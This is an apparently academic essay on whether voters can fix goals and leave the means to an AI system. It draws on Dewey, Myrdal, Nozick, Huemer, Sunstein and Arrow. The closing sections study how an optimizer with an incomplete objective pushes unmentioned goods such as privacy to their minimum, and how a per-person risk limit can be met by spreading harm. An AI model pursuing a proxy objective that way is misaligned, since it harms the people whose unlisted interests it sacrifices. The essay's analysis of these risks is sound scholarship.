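Dewey did not think that people make up all their values on the spot. He accepted that judgment eventually runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear". While the walker considers the log, she takes it for granted that she would rather not be hurt. She may question even that some other day, perhaps because of what happens on this one, but she cannot question everything at once. (This sits awkwardly with Dewey's hostility to fixed ends, and Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, thinks he never satisfactorily resolved the tension.)

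A defender can use this concession. If people always hold something dear when they deliberate, they can state it on the ballot, and the machine can treat their answers as fixed until the next vote. But people rarely mention what they hold dear until something threatens it. If a friend had asked the walker before she set out what she wanted from the afternoon, she would have said the lake, without adding that she didn't want to cross a ditch on a narrow log to get there. The residents who voted to cut road deaths said nothing about cameras, probably for the same reason.

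Dewey also thought that past choices can guide new ones. People who have often chosen between two goods develop an order of priority, as do communities. He treated these priorities as presumptions, which deserve more trust when the new situation resembles the old ones and when people carefully checked how their earlier choices turned out, and less when society is changing quickly. So he presumably would not have objected to voters giving a machine some standing priorities for familiar decisions.

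The philosopher Lowell Nissen thinks the whole account fails. Dewey wanted to replace the traditional contrast between things valuable in themselves and things valuable for what they bring about, so that means and ends would differ only in when they occur. Nissen replies that Dewey never shows what is wrong with the traditional contrast. He also denies that the relation between means and ends is the same in both directions, or that people always prize the means as much as the end.

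A visit to the dentist shows why these criticisms are plausible. The patient wants relief from toothache for its own sake and puts up with the drill to get it. She does not prize the drilling as much as the relief, and nobody seeks the relief in order to have a tooth drilled. Nissen also complains that Dewey cannot account for "external" means, those that do not become part of the end. Drilling is one of these, since it does not become part of the comfort that follows as bricks become part of a house. Nissen also thinks Dewey comes close to a utopian belief that means necessarily resemble their ends, and drilling does not resemble comfort.

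Nissen seems right about cases like the dentist, but these cases do little to help a defender of the ends–means reply. The patient can accept the traditional contrast between ends and means and still decide, on hearing the price, to live with a mild toothache. The argument against the reply only requires that learning about the means sometimes changes how much people want the end.

Nissen's other criticism, that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for achieving it, is more damaging. When the walker finds a sturdy log and crosses, Dewey would say that her end has become definite, but Nissen would say that only her plan has, because her goal was the lake throughout. If Nissen is right, much of what Dewey counts as forming an end is just planning, which citizens could hand to a machine without giving it any influence over their goals. The walker changes her goal only if she turns back. Dewey's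 argument against the reply therefore has to rest on cases in which people give up a goal, or at least want it less than before. A defender of the reply can fairly ask how common those cases are in politics.

### From the ditch to public policy

In *The public and its problems* (1927), Dewey answers Walter Lippmann, who argued that complex modern societies had room for only a minimal kind of democracy. Dewey compares the citizen to someone wearing a shoe and the expert to a shoemaker. The wearer knows best that the shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

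In Dewey's shoe comparison, as in the ends–means reply, the citizen describes the trouble and the expert mends it. But the wearer feels the pinch only after the shoemaker has made the shoe. She could not have described it in advance, and her knowledge is useless unless she can go back to the shop. Dewey also gave experts a smaller job than the shoemaker's. He wanted them to discover and publish the facts on which policy depends, but not to frame the policies, which is what Sætra's magical decision box does.

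One of Dewey's reasons was that a class of experts grows remote from everyone else and acquires interests of its own. An AI system might not have such interests, although the company that built it would. Remoteness is harder to avoid. A system that schedules buses can measure how late they run, but it will have no data showing that a stop feels dangerous at night unless somebody reports it or thinks to collect the information.

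Dewey's examples are mostly about one person deciding for herself. The political scientist Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, makes a similar claim about government. He imagines an administrator who is responsible for policy on inflation and tries to be thoroughly rational:

- The administrator lists every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash.
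- He works out how much of each value is equal to how much of every other, which means finding out what members of society care about.
- He outlines every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls.
- He compares them all and chooses the one that achieves the most.

This procedure separates ends from means, as the ends–means reply does. Lindblom contrasts it with the method of an administrator who starts with the simple goal of keeping prices level. The administrator lets a few other goals, such as full employment, complicate that aim, but he doesn't try to rank them, and he ignores most other values for the time being. A table from the article, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* reproduces, describes choosing goals and analyzing policies under the administrator's method as "closely intertwined". Lindblom argues that officials choose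 values and policies together. An official who picks a policy with slightly more inflation and slightly more employment has also decided how to weigh one against the other, at least at that margin.

Part of Lindblom's case is weaker now than it was in 1959. He was writing about people who had too little time to compare every policy, and a capable AI system could compare far more policies than any office could then. But greater computing power does not help much with the list of values. The system could calculate how many jobs each policy would eliminate and how much it would protect people's savings, but not how many jobs a given amount of savings is worth to the public if the public has no view about that.

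Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. In the city, a mother may support rebuilding the junctions because her children cross them, and a builder because he needs the work. Unlike the people Berlin imagined, who agreed on ends, the mother and the builder agree on a means while still disagreeing about ends. A government that insisted on settling the ends first might reopen an unnecessary quarrel.

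However, Lindblom's argument is only limited support for the case against AI rule. His administrator is an official, and if officials choose values whenever they choose policies, many citizens had little say over those choices even before machines were involved.

### Two readings of Dewey

Critics of AI rule can draw a modest conclusion from Dewey's argument or a much more ambitious one.

On the **weak reading**, citizens must be able to revise their ends once they know what pursuing them would involve, and a machine can allow this. In the city, it could publish the table of plans before construction began, ask residents whether they still wanted what they had voted for, and recompute with their new answers. Similarly, if a guide went ahead and told the walker about the log and the bear, she would have as much reason to turn around as if she had seen them herself. The ditch example doesn't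 require the person who reconsiders the end to be the one who measures the ditch.

On the **strong reading**, citizens form their ends by working on the means themselves, and no report can replace that work. Handing the means to a machine would then stop citizens from developing the ends it was supposed to serve. Consulting residents more would not solve this, because they would not have done the work needed to form considered answers.

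Dewey seems to have been closer to the strong reading. Levine writes in *democracy as education, education for democracy* that Dewey defined democracy as any process by which a community collectively learns, though Levine admits that this definition has difficulties. In an early essay quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey wrote that humanity cannot be content with a good "procured from without". *Democracy versus the Domination of Instrumental Rationality* (Cruickshank, 2014) defends Dewey's view that citizens should value taking part in public life as good in itself.

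Cruickshank's point is a separate reason to object to delegation. If taking part is good in itself, citizens lose something when a machine takes over, even if they would have arrived at the same ends. That could be true even if Dewey was wrong about how people form ends. Equally, working on policies might be the only way to form sensible ends even if it isn't good in itself.

The best argument for the strong reading is that a report contains only what its author thought to include. A resident who helps redesign a junction may notice that the new crossing cuts an old people's home off from the park, an effect that nobody had thought to measure and that she was not looking for. She also argues with people who use the junction differently, and she may stop being certain about parking after talking to a wheelchair user. A table of deaths, minutes and costs would have given her no reason to have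 that conversation.

But the strong reading is too demanding as a general rule. Hardly anyone has helped to draft a tax law, so almost nobody would have properly formed ends about taxation, and the same would be true of nearly every other subject in every existing democracy. If 30 residents of a city of 500,000 spent six months designing road plans, the other 499,970 would still learn about the plans from a report, much as they would if a machine had designed them. Working on a plan can also change people's ends for bad reasons. For example, a volunteer may come to favor a proposal because she has spent a year on it.

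None of Dewey's examples shows which reading is right, because the walker and the buyer receive the results of their own investigations. A city could separate investigating from receiving results by randomly assigning willing residents either to spend several months designing road plans or to receive a full account of the finished plans. It could then compare how the groups weighed safety, cost and travel time. If their priorities were roughly the same, good reporting would probably be enough. If they differed, the city would still need to find out whether the designers had learned something or had grown attached to their designs.

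### Vaccines and floods

How much either reading weakens the ends–means reply depends on the decision. Suppose a health agency has enough vaccine for ten clinics and wants to deliver all of it before it spoils, with as little driving as possible. One van can visit the ten clinics in 3,628,800 orders. Routing software finds a good one, and probably nobody at the agency could explain why it is better than the others.

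It is hard to imagine anyone looking at the winning route and deciding that fewer clinics should have vaccine. The routes differ by some miles of driving but are otherwise much the same in every respect people care about. The agency has also made similar deliveries before and seen the results, so it can rely on its old priorities, as Dewey allowed. In this case, citizens can fix the end and leave the means to a machine.

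Now suppose that the van can reach only nine clinics before the vaccine spoils. The tenth is in a remote village of 40 people, and driving there would mean missing a clinic that serves 400 people in a town with its own hospital. The choice of route has become a choice about who goes without. People who agreed completely about delivering the vaccine may disagree about this, and some of them will not know what they think until they hear about the village. The software will still return a route. Unless somebody has told it to flag such cases, the new route will look just like the old one. (Boston ran into a problem of this general kind when it tried to recompute its school timetable.)

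In other cases, people revise the goal itself. Imagine a town that votes to stop its river from flooding. The surest method is a high wall along the bank, but when the residents see the drawings, many of them realize that the wall would hide the river, which is the reason they live there. An engineer then suggests lowering the playing fields and letting them flood every winter to keep the water out of the houses. The residents are delighted, because it turns out that they only wanted to stop the floods from reaching their homes.

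On the weak reading, a machine could have helped the residents reach the same conclusion by showing them the wall and the playing fields side by side. But they had told it to stop the river from flooding, and the playing fields plan lets it flood part of the town every year. A system that applied the vote literally would have discarded that plan before anyone saw it. To let people revise their ends, the system would have to show them some plans that don't meet the ends they have already chosen.

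## Side constraints and tradeoffs as values that attach to the means

Even people who know exactly what they want can object to how they get it. Suppose a country votes to have an army of 100,000 soldiers within two years, and nobody regrets the vote later. An AI system finds two ways to raise the army. The government could draft 100,000 people by lottery and pay each of them $15,000 a year, or it could offer $40,000 a year and attract as many volunteers. Assume the two armies would fight equally well.

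The draft costs taxpayers $1.5 billion a year in pay and the volunteers cost $4 billion, so a system told to reach the goal as cheaply as possible would choose the draft. Part of the saving is an illusion, because conscripts who could have earned more elsewhere bear a cost that taxpayers avoid. Citizens who agree on the size of the army could still object to either method. Many would object that the state should not force people to become soldiers in order to save money. Others would object to paid recruitment, because $40,000 mostly tempts people with poor prospects, and they think every class should share the danger.

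In *Ends and Means in Political Economy*, first published in the early 1930s, the economist Gunnar Myrdal (1958) described how economists try to keep such objections out of their work. They split a policy question into an initial situation, alternative means and a hypothetical end, and hope to confine every value judgment to the end. If this worked, everything else would be science, and the ends–means reply would be nearly right.

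Myrdal thought the division between choosing ends and choosing means did not work. People care about means in themselves, as opponents of the military draft do. Every policy also has what he called by-effects, or results other than the intended one. A draft would interrupt apprenticeships, and it might create friendships between people who would otherwise never have met. *Monetary Policy and Value Judgments* (Barbaroux and Bellet, 2014) quotes his conclusion that ends "cease to be the sole value premises". Instead, people have to judge each combination of end, means and by-effects as a whole.

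Side effects are easier for a defender of the reply to handle. An interrupted apprenticeship, for example, is an outcome, so voters can include it among their ends if somebody foresees it. Values that attach to the means are harder to handle, and so is the number of possible combinations.

Myrdal had to deal with those numbers when he directed a large study of American race relations. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944) repeated that people value means and by-effects as well as goals, and added that these valuations often conflict within one person. Ideally, he thought, researchers would take every significant set of values, relate it to the facts and draw up a practical program for it. His team did not have the resources, so it picked one set for a preliminary analysis and left the others for later. Values can conflict even within one set. In the book's example, progress may mean sacrificing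 some stability and order, and somebody then has to define a compromise between them.

According to Barbaroux and Bellet, Myrdal thought economists could make a general recommendation only where different groups' interests were in harmony, which he considered rare.

### Goals and side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished a goal of minimizing violations of people's rights from a side constraint against committing them. A defender might answer that citizens can add their objections to the means to the list of ends. If they dislike compulsion, for example, they can make "as little compulsion as possible" a goal and give it a weight. But many of them mean their objection as a side constraint, which a weighted goal doesn't capture.

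In one of Nozick's examples, a crime has enraged a mob, and an official could calm it by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. Suppose the mob will otherwise kill five innocent people. If the official's goal is to minimize violations of rights, he punishes the innocent person, because one violation is fewer than five. A side constraint forbids this, because it applies to what he does and not to the total number of violations.

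An optimizer, a program that searches for the option with the best score, also treats penalties and side constraints differently. Suppose it subtracts ten points for every violation. Punishing the innocent man is one violation and scores −10, while leaving him alone leads to five and scores −50, so it punishes him. Raising the penalty to a million points doesn't change the choice, since the scores become −1 million and −5 million. But if the program has a side constraint against punishing the innocent, it deletes that option before it scores anything.

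The engineers would have to write the constraint carefully. Suppose they count only the state's own violations, added up over ten years. If punishing one innocent person today would prevent the state's courts from wrongly punishing five next year, the system would again punish that person. To express what Nozick had in mind, the constraint has to apply to each act separately.

The same distinction explains why treating privacy as one more goal would not satisfy a resident who thinks the city must not track people at all. Suppose that without plan A's cameras, insurers would persuade even more drivers to fit tracking devices. A system that minimized tracking would then install the cameras, and she would object just as strongly.

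However, a machine can still respect her objection. "The city may not log the movements of cars" is a good instruction, and a program will follow it more reliably than many police forces would. Nozick's distinction shows only that a list of goals is not enough.

### The price of a limit

Many constraints contain a number. "No more than two extra minutes per commute" looks like a simple prohibition, but it also contains a tradeoff. Mathematicians write such problems in the form:

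maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c

In the city, x is a plan, f(x) is the number of deaths it avoids each year, g(x) is the number of minutes it adds to each commute for the poorest fifth, and c is the limit on those minutes. Call the best result available under the limit V(c). The **shadow price** of the limit is how much more of the goal the city could have if it loosened the limit by one unit, or V(c + 1) − V(c). (Where plans vary smoothly, economists use the slope of V instead.)

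Ignoring cost, only plan B is permissible under a limit of 2 minutes, and it avoids 22 deaths. A limit of 3 minutes also permits plan C, which avoids 26. The shadow price at a limit of 2 is therefore four lives a year. A city that chooses 2 refuses to accept the extra minute in exchange for those lives, whether or not anyone mentioned this tradeoff during the campaign.

| Limit on extra minutes | Best permissible plan | Deaths avoided per year | Deaths per minute that would select the same plan |
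|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | B | 22 | More than 2 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | C | 26 | Between 1⅓ and 2 |
| 6 or more | A | 30 | Less than 1⅓ |

The last column gives the weights that lead to the same plan as each limit. Plan C avoids four more deaths than plan B and adds two more minutes, so anyone who prefers B on these figures must value a minute more than two avoided deaths. A resident might refuse on principle to weigh lives against minutes and vote for a limit of 2 because it sounded reasonable. She would get the same plan as someone who did weigh them and valued the minutes very highly.

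She also could not tell from the number alone how many more people would die because of her limit. Loosening it from 2 to 3 minutes saves four lives a year, but loosening it from 3 to 4 saves no more, because no plan adds exactly four minutes.

A limit and a weight can lead to different choices when the options change. Suppose engineers discover a plan D that avoids 60 deaths and adds three minutes. With a weight of three deaths per minute, D scores 60 − 9 = 51 and beats B, which scores 19. With a limit of 2, the system still chooses B, although the limit now results in 38 additional deaths a year instead of four. The residents might keep their limit even then, as many people would keep a ban on punishing the innocent, but more likely they never imagined that such a plan could exist.

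The choice between a limit and a weight can even determine which plan is chosen. If C avoided only 24 deaths, it would still be chosen under a limit of 3 but not under any weight, because A would beat it at any weight below 2 and B would beat it at any weight above 1. An engineer who had to decide whether the voters meant a limit or a weight could therefore choose the plan without realizing it.

Although the legal scholar Laurence Tribe had written about the limits of instrumental rationality in 1973, he argues in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* that analysts can use shadow prices even for values that nobody can measure in money. They would describe in words what natural beauty or fairness requires, then calculate what the public would have to give up to meet that description. Analysts of the Delaware estuary had put a dollar value on cleaner water by estimating its benefits for swimming,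 fishing and boating, using methods Tribe thought highly questionable. Someone who cared about the creatures in the water could instead say how clean the river ought to be for their sake, and the analysts could work out what that would require the public to give up. Whoever was responsible for the decision would then judge whether the result was worth it. Tribe also suggests tightening a constraint gradually to see how quickly the sacrifices grow.

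An AI system could do this work very well, and it would bring hidden tradeoffs into the open. But Tribe notes that people's preferences often have thresholds. Most people would probably not let air quality fall below a certain point, even in exchange for an unlimited right to pollute. Giving air quality a single weight would misrepresent their preferences, since they might accept slightly dirtier air when it was clean but refuse any further loss when it was barely fit to breathe.

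He has a deeper worry about why people have a right. They may need a shared understanding that the right to breathe or to see belongs to them because it is part of who they are. An analyst who assigns them the same right because it is efficient doesn't give them that understanding. This hardly matters for two minutes of a commute, which a city can reasonably set by comparing costs, but it matters much more for a ban on torture, because people who rely on the ban want to know that it will remain even if the costs change.

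### Bans and small probabilities

Even an absolute ban, which contains no number, can involve these tradeoffs. If the city's residents decide that the city may keep the cameras but must never fine an innocent driver, every fine still carries some chance of breaking that rule, because cameras sometimes misread license plates.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem with the case of a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can save them only by shooting the skier. Suppose that killing the innocent is absolutely forbidden, and that the skier is innocent if he is causing the avalanche by accident but not if he means to kill. The bystander does not know whether he means to kill.

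Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to read an absolute ban in cases like this, and finds each of them troubling:

- The ban applies whenever there is any chance of a violation. No court could then convict anyone, because there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent, and the city could not issue a single fine.
- The ban applies only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply. For a large enough benefit, the city could fine a driver who was 99 percent likely to be innocent.
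- The ban applies when the chance of a violation is above some threshold. This is the most sensible reading, but somebody has to set the threshold.

A threshold also gives odd results when risks accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and two skiers on separate mountains each have a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either skier, whatever happens to the other. But if he shoots both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is nearly 8 percent, so the rule forbids shooting both even though it permits each shooting.

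This gets much worse when a system makes many decisions. Suppose the city's threshold is 1 percent, but it issues fines only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times smaller, or 1 in 100,000. Over a million fines, it would fine about ten innocent drivers on average, and the chance of fining at least one would be more than 99.99 percent. If the ban applies to the combined risk of all the fines, the city has to stop issuing them. Huemer argues that the same reasoning would prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

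The city never intends to fine the innocent, but that is not enough to exempt it from the ban. Huemer gives the example of a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The pilot could say that he did not intend to harm innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone he bombed had been a soldier. To reject this excuse, we have to say that he may not deliberately harm people whom he has good reason to think innocent, and then specify how good the reason must be.

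A better repair is to limit the risk to each person. A driver who faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful fine has little to complain about, even if a few other drivers are wrongly fined. But Huemer shows that this rule can permit atrocities. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier in a just war has two ways to end it. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 percent risk.

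Few human officers would read a rule that way. An optimizer with a limit on each person's risk might well do so, since spreading a harm over more people is an easy way to stay within the limit. The city could prevent this by also capping the total number of wrongful fines, but it would then have replaced its absolute ban with two numerical limits.

Huemer would rather give up absolute bans. He gives a violation that is certain to occur a large but finite weight W, and a violation with probability p the weight p × W. If fining an innocent driver is 200 times as bad as fining a guilty one is good, the city should issue a fine only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 201. A machine could apply this rule easily. But the rule turns the side constraint back into a weight, so a large enough gain would justify fining a driver whom the city knew to be innocent. Nozick seems to have meant to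 exclude that, although Huemer points out that Nozick nearly takes back his absolutism in a footnote.

A reasonable compromise may be for the residents to forbid the city to fine anyone it knows to be innocent, whatever the gain, and to decide separately how many honest mistakes they will tolerate. That would keep most of what people want from an absolute ban, but the residents would still have to set a number for the mistakes.

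### Putting constraints to a vote

The obvious reply is that citizens can vote on constraints as well as goals. The city's ballot could include a limit on extra minutes, a ban on logging cars and a maximum number of wrongful fines. Constraints are no harder to vote on than goals, and if residents saw the shadow price of each limit before voting, they would understand their choice better than most voters do now.

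Citizens could not see what their limits would require them to give up until the AI system had produced some provisional plans. They would therefore have to set those limits afterwards, much as the weak reading of Dewey requires, but this seems tolerable.

Deciding who should vote on a constraint is harder when the constraint protects a minority. Suppose that people of draft age are a tenth of the voters in the country that wants an army. The other nine tenths can vote to draft them and enjoy lower taxes. On Nozick's view, individuals have rights that a majority may not vote away, so a ballot should not settle the matter. Democracies commonly deal with this through constitutions and courts. The same constitution could bind an AI system, but somebody would have to translate its phrases into conditions that a program can check.

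Tribe's essay suggests another problem with votes: they record only what people want. A median strip in Los Angeles County had just 11 to 18 inches of soil, too little for real trees, so officials installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs. If the goal was to give drivers something green to see, the plastic trees met it and needed no water. Tribe quotes an article in *Science* that suggested teaching people to value cheap substitutes for nature. If the lesson worked, voters would see no reason to prefer real trees and would reject any constraint in favor of them. Tribe wanted the law to move beyond wants and recognize "rights" in natural objects.

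But these are objections to majority rule and to government by preference, whoever carries out the decisions. People who accept that an elected human government may introduce a draft or plant plastic trees cannot use these objections against AI in particular unless they show that a machine makes such decisions more likely or harder to resist.

The argument from side constraints therefore defeats the claim that citizens need to choose only the ends. It is compatible with letting a machine find the best plan within limits that citizens have chosen, but those citizens would have much more to decide. Besides the nine words on its ballot, the city would need a rule about cameras, a figure for the minutes and another for the budget. Although nobody's end is to fine innocent drivers, residents would also have to decide how many wrongful fines a year they would accept.

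## What a vote on goals leaves undecided

Limits are only some of what the city's ballot left open. Before an AI system could rank the road plans, somebody would have to settle at least six things:

- The measure. Residents may have meant total deaths or deaths per mile driven. If a plan makes people drive a tenth less, and a tenth fewer of them die, it improves the total but not the rate.
- The weights. The earlier scores showed that the plans can reverse their order when the value of a minute changes.
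- The time horizon. Suppose plan A's cameras wear out every five years and plan B's junctions last for thirty. Over five years A costs 10 million and B costs 40 million. Over thirty years A costs 60 million and B still costs 40 million.
- Whose outcomes count. If plan A sends impatient drivers through a neighboring town, where five more people a year die, it avoids 30 deaths in the city but only 25 overall. That is fewer than plan C.
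- The attitude to risk. The deaths in the table are forecasts. Suppose plan C would almost certainly avoid 26, while plan A is equally likely to avoid 10 or 50. A is better on average, but a cautious city might choose C.
- The limits. These include the budget and any ban on tracking cars.

If each of these had only three sensible answers, there would already be 729 possible specifications.

### One mandate, three plans

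A **faithful specification** is one that fits everything the voters decided. An engineer could defend each of these as a faithful specification of "cut road deaths without hurting poorer commuters or overspending":

| Specification | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the most deaths, with at most 8 extra minutes and at most 45 million spent | 30 | 22 | 26 | A |
| Avoid the most deaths, with at most 2 extra minutes | Not allowed | 22 | Not allowed | B |
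| Highest score, where score = deaths avoided − 2 × minutes − 0.1 × millions | 17 | 16 | 17.5 | C |

A resident could fairly object to the 8-minute limit. Someone who commutes twice a day for 240 days a year would lose 48 hours a year under plan A, which is hard to describe as "without hurting poorer commuters". But no plan meets that condition literally, so any usable reading has to allow some harm. Even if the city drops the 8-minute limit, the other two specifications still conflict.

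A small change in the scoring formula's numbers can also change the result. If the weight on a minute falls from 2 to 1.8, plan A wins. Few residents probably had a view about that difference when they voted.

One remedy is a longer ballot, perhaps one that shows how much slightly loosening each limit would advance the chosen goals. This would help where voters left something out by accident. But sometimes people leave a gap because they could not have agreed on how to fill it.

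### Gaps that people leave on purpose

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people settle legal disputes by agreeing on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. Like the mother and the builder who both wanted the junctions rebuilt, people can support a law to protect endangered species for quite different reasons.

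People also often accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as Sunstein (1994) points out in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*. For example, they favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. He thinks Congress could often create large regulatory agencies only because legislators settled for words like "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". Others then had to decide what those words meant. The city's mandate is an agreement of this kind.

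Gluck and Bressman's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staffers on how they draft laws. According to Jotwell, 99 percent cited the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity in statutes, 93 percent the complexity of the issue, 92 percent lack of time, and 91 percent a wish to leave the decision to an agency.

AI could address two of these reasons by drafting definitions quickly and showing legislators what each would lead to in complicated cases. It would help much less with consensus, and might well make it harder to reach. Suppose 40 percent of the city's residents want plan A, 35 percent want plan B and 25 percent want plan C, and everyone would vote against a measure that clearly led to a plan other than their own. The nine vague words could pass unanimously, but no precise version would get more than 40 percent.

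Sunstein thinks vagueness and narrowness are useful because they let people who disagree deeply live under the same laws without attacking each other's most basic commitments. They also postpone the argument. When legislators write "reasonable", they can expect somebody to fight over the word later, in an agency hearing or a lawsuit. If an AI system turns the word into a number and nobody notices, that fight never happens. This version of the depoliticization charge is more specific, and I think more convincing, than the complaint that machines treat every question as technical.

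A defender of the ends–means reply could say that people who knowingly leave a gap have authorized somebody else to fill it. That is often true of legislators. In the survey, 82 percent of staffers knew by name the doctrine under which courts then deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so they had a fair idea of who would decide. It is less obviously true of residents who read nine words on a ballot. Even where it is true, the defender is now claiming that citizens choose some of the ends and who decides the rest, which is weaker than the original claim that citizens choose the ends.

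The reply asks citizens to agree on general goals and leaves the particulars to the machine. Sunstein's work also suggests that this order may be awkward, because he finds that people who disagree on a general principle can often agree on a particular case. He quotes Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past sentences instead of working out a rational scheme of its own. Breyer said the commission couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. If you and your friends each ranked every crime by how much punishment it deserves, he said, your lists wouldn't match. Similarly, residents who could never agree on a scoring formula might agree on plan C.

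### Three majorities that cannot all win

When the text of a law doesn't settle a case, a judge may ask what the legislature intended. Manning (2015) describes a long-standing doubt about whether legislatures have any intention on the hard issues that reach the courts, although he says newer research, including Gluck and Bressman's survey, has called it into question. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* gives examples that support the doubt. A legislator under pressure from both sides may never think about the specific cases a vague provision will cover, or legislators may disagree about the provision itself. Either way, the provision has no determinate meaning even on the day it passes.

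Voters can be in the same position even when each of them has thought everything through. Imagine a country with three equal blocs of voters:

| Bloc | Lower taxes | More services | Balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Builders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borrowers | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc wants something possible because it is willing to give something up. Cutters accept fewer services, builders accept higher taxes and borrowers accept a deficit. If the country votes on each aim separately, lower taxes, more services and a balanced budget all pass with two thirds of the vote. But the government can't deliver all three unless tax cuts pay for themselves or there is waste to cut. If it now raises and spends 100 billion, cutting taxes by 5 billion and adding 5 billion of services will leave it 10 billion short.

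An AI system with these three aims has to abandon one of them, even though two thirds of the voters wanted each one. Studying the public more closely would not solve the problem, because the system could learn exactly what every voter would give up and still find no answer for the public as a whole.

Voting on whole packages may not help either. Suppose no group can have everything it wants. Cutters would rather keep the balanced budget than the lower taxes, builders would rather keep the services than the balanced budget, and borrowers would rather keep the lower taxes than the services. Then the cutters' package beats the builders', the builders' beats the borrowers', and the borrowers' beats the cutters', each by two to one. Since every package loses to another, the winner depends on the order in which somebody puts them to a vote.

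The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses the same pattern to introduce a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent social ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must rank the first above the second. The social ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. And no one person's preferences may always determine the social ranking. A more intelligent machine would not get around this result, because it is a fact about voting rules.

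The public does sometimes have a view. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen said that majority rule tends to become inconsistent when people are dividing a cake and each wants a bigger slice, but that voters can be quite consistent about something that outrages nearly all of them, such as a government's failure to prevent a famine. Decisions about taxes and services are much more like dividing the cake than like responding to a famine.

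Sen (1999) also argued that votes leave out information we need. They show how each person ranks the options, but not how much one person gains or loses compared with another. Arrow's impossibility disappears if society can use such comparisons, even rough ones. For example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we cannot put an exact number on anyone's loss.

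A government could ask the three blocs how much each aim matters to them and help those who would lose most. That might improve on counting votes, but someone would still have to decide how to compare a builder's lost clinic with a cutter's higher tax bill, and what to do about people who exaggerate, and neither question would have been on the ballot.

### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

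A system that ranks policies has to make these choices. It gives privacy no weight if its objective doesn't mention it, and even without a rule about the future, it has to stop counting effects at some point. A language model given an ambiguous instruction likewise has to act on some reading of it. Refusing to choose isn't neutral, because the city would keep its present roads and at least 22 more people would die each year than under any of the plans.

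Contracts have the same problem. FindLaw explains that when a contract doesn't cover an issue, the law needs default rules to settle disputes, and that refusing to enforce incomplete contracts would itself be a default rule. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that gaps in a machine's objective are as fundamental as those in contracts, and that better engineering alone won't remove them.

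How much harm can a gap do? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this for a simplified world. People in this world care about L different goods, and more of any good is always better. A machine receives an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. In symbols:

maximize P(the J listed goods) subject to C(all L goods) ≤ 0

P is the machine's objective, and C is the use of scarce resources. More of any good raises C, so once the resources are fully used, the machine can increase one good only by reducing another. Each good also has a minimum level.

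The paper first proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every unlisted good is at its floor. If some unlisted good were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed good, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, since the listed goods may be worth more than what people lose. But the main theorem gives conditions under which it must be. For any level of overall welfare, however low, the machine will eventually push people below it if the floor of some unlisted good is low enough, whichever goods are on the list. The theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that welfare level (a condition called compactness). It also assumes that the machine keeps optimizing the same objective forever.

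The paper illustrates this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only the first two into the objective because those are easier to measure. In the simulation, total value rises for a while and then falls below where it began. The same happens with every other pair the designers might have chosen.

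A city with only three road plans is in much less danger, because its system can do no worse than choose the worst of the three. The theorem applies more closely to a system that can invent plans. If such a system has millions of possible road layouts and a goal that omits privacy, it will accept any amount of surveillance that prevents one more death.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem does not quite explain why optimizing a partial objective goes wrong, because it shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. In one of his examples, happiness and beauty are equally valuable and neither can fall below zero. If the world starts with 3 units of each, a machine that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If the world starts with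 2 units of each, the same machine raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth also points out that the theorem does not apply to any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although partial objectives can obviously cause harm on such views too.

He proposes a condition that seems easier to apply. Suppose some unlisted good is above its floor today, and any possible world in which it hit the floor would be worse than the present one. Then any final state the machine settles on must be worse than doing nothing. The city's residents could discuss whether this condition holds. They might ask whether they would accept a city with no privacy in exchange for the safest roads anyone could build. If they would not, they should not let a system optimize road safety indefinitely unless its goals include privacy.

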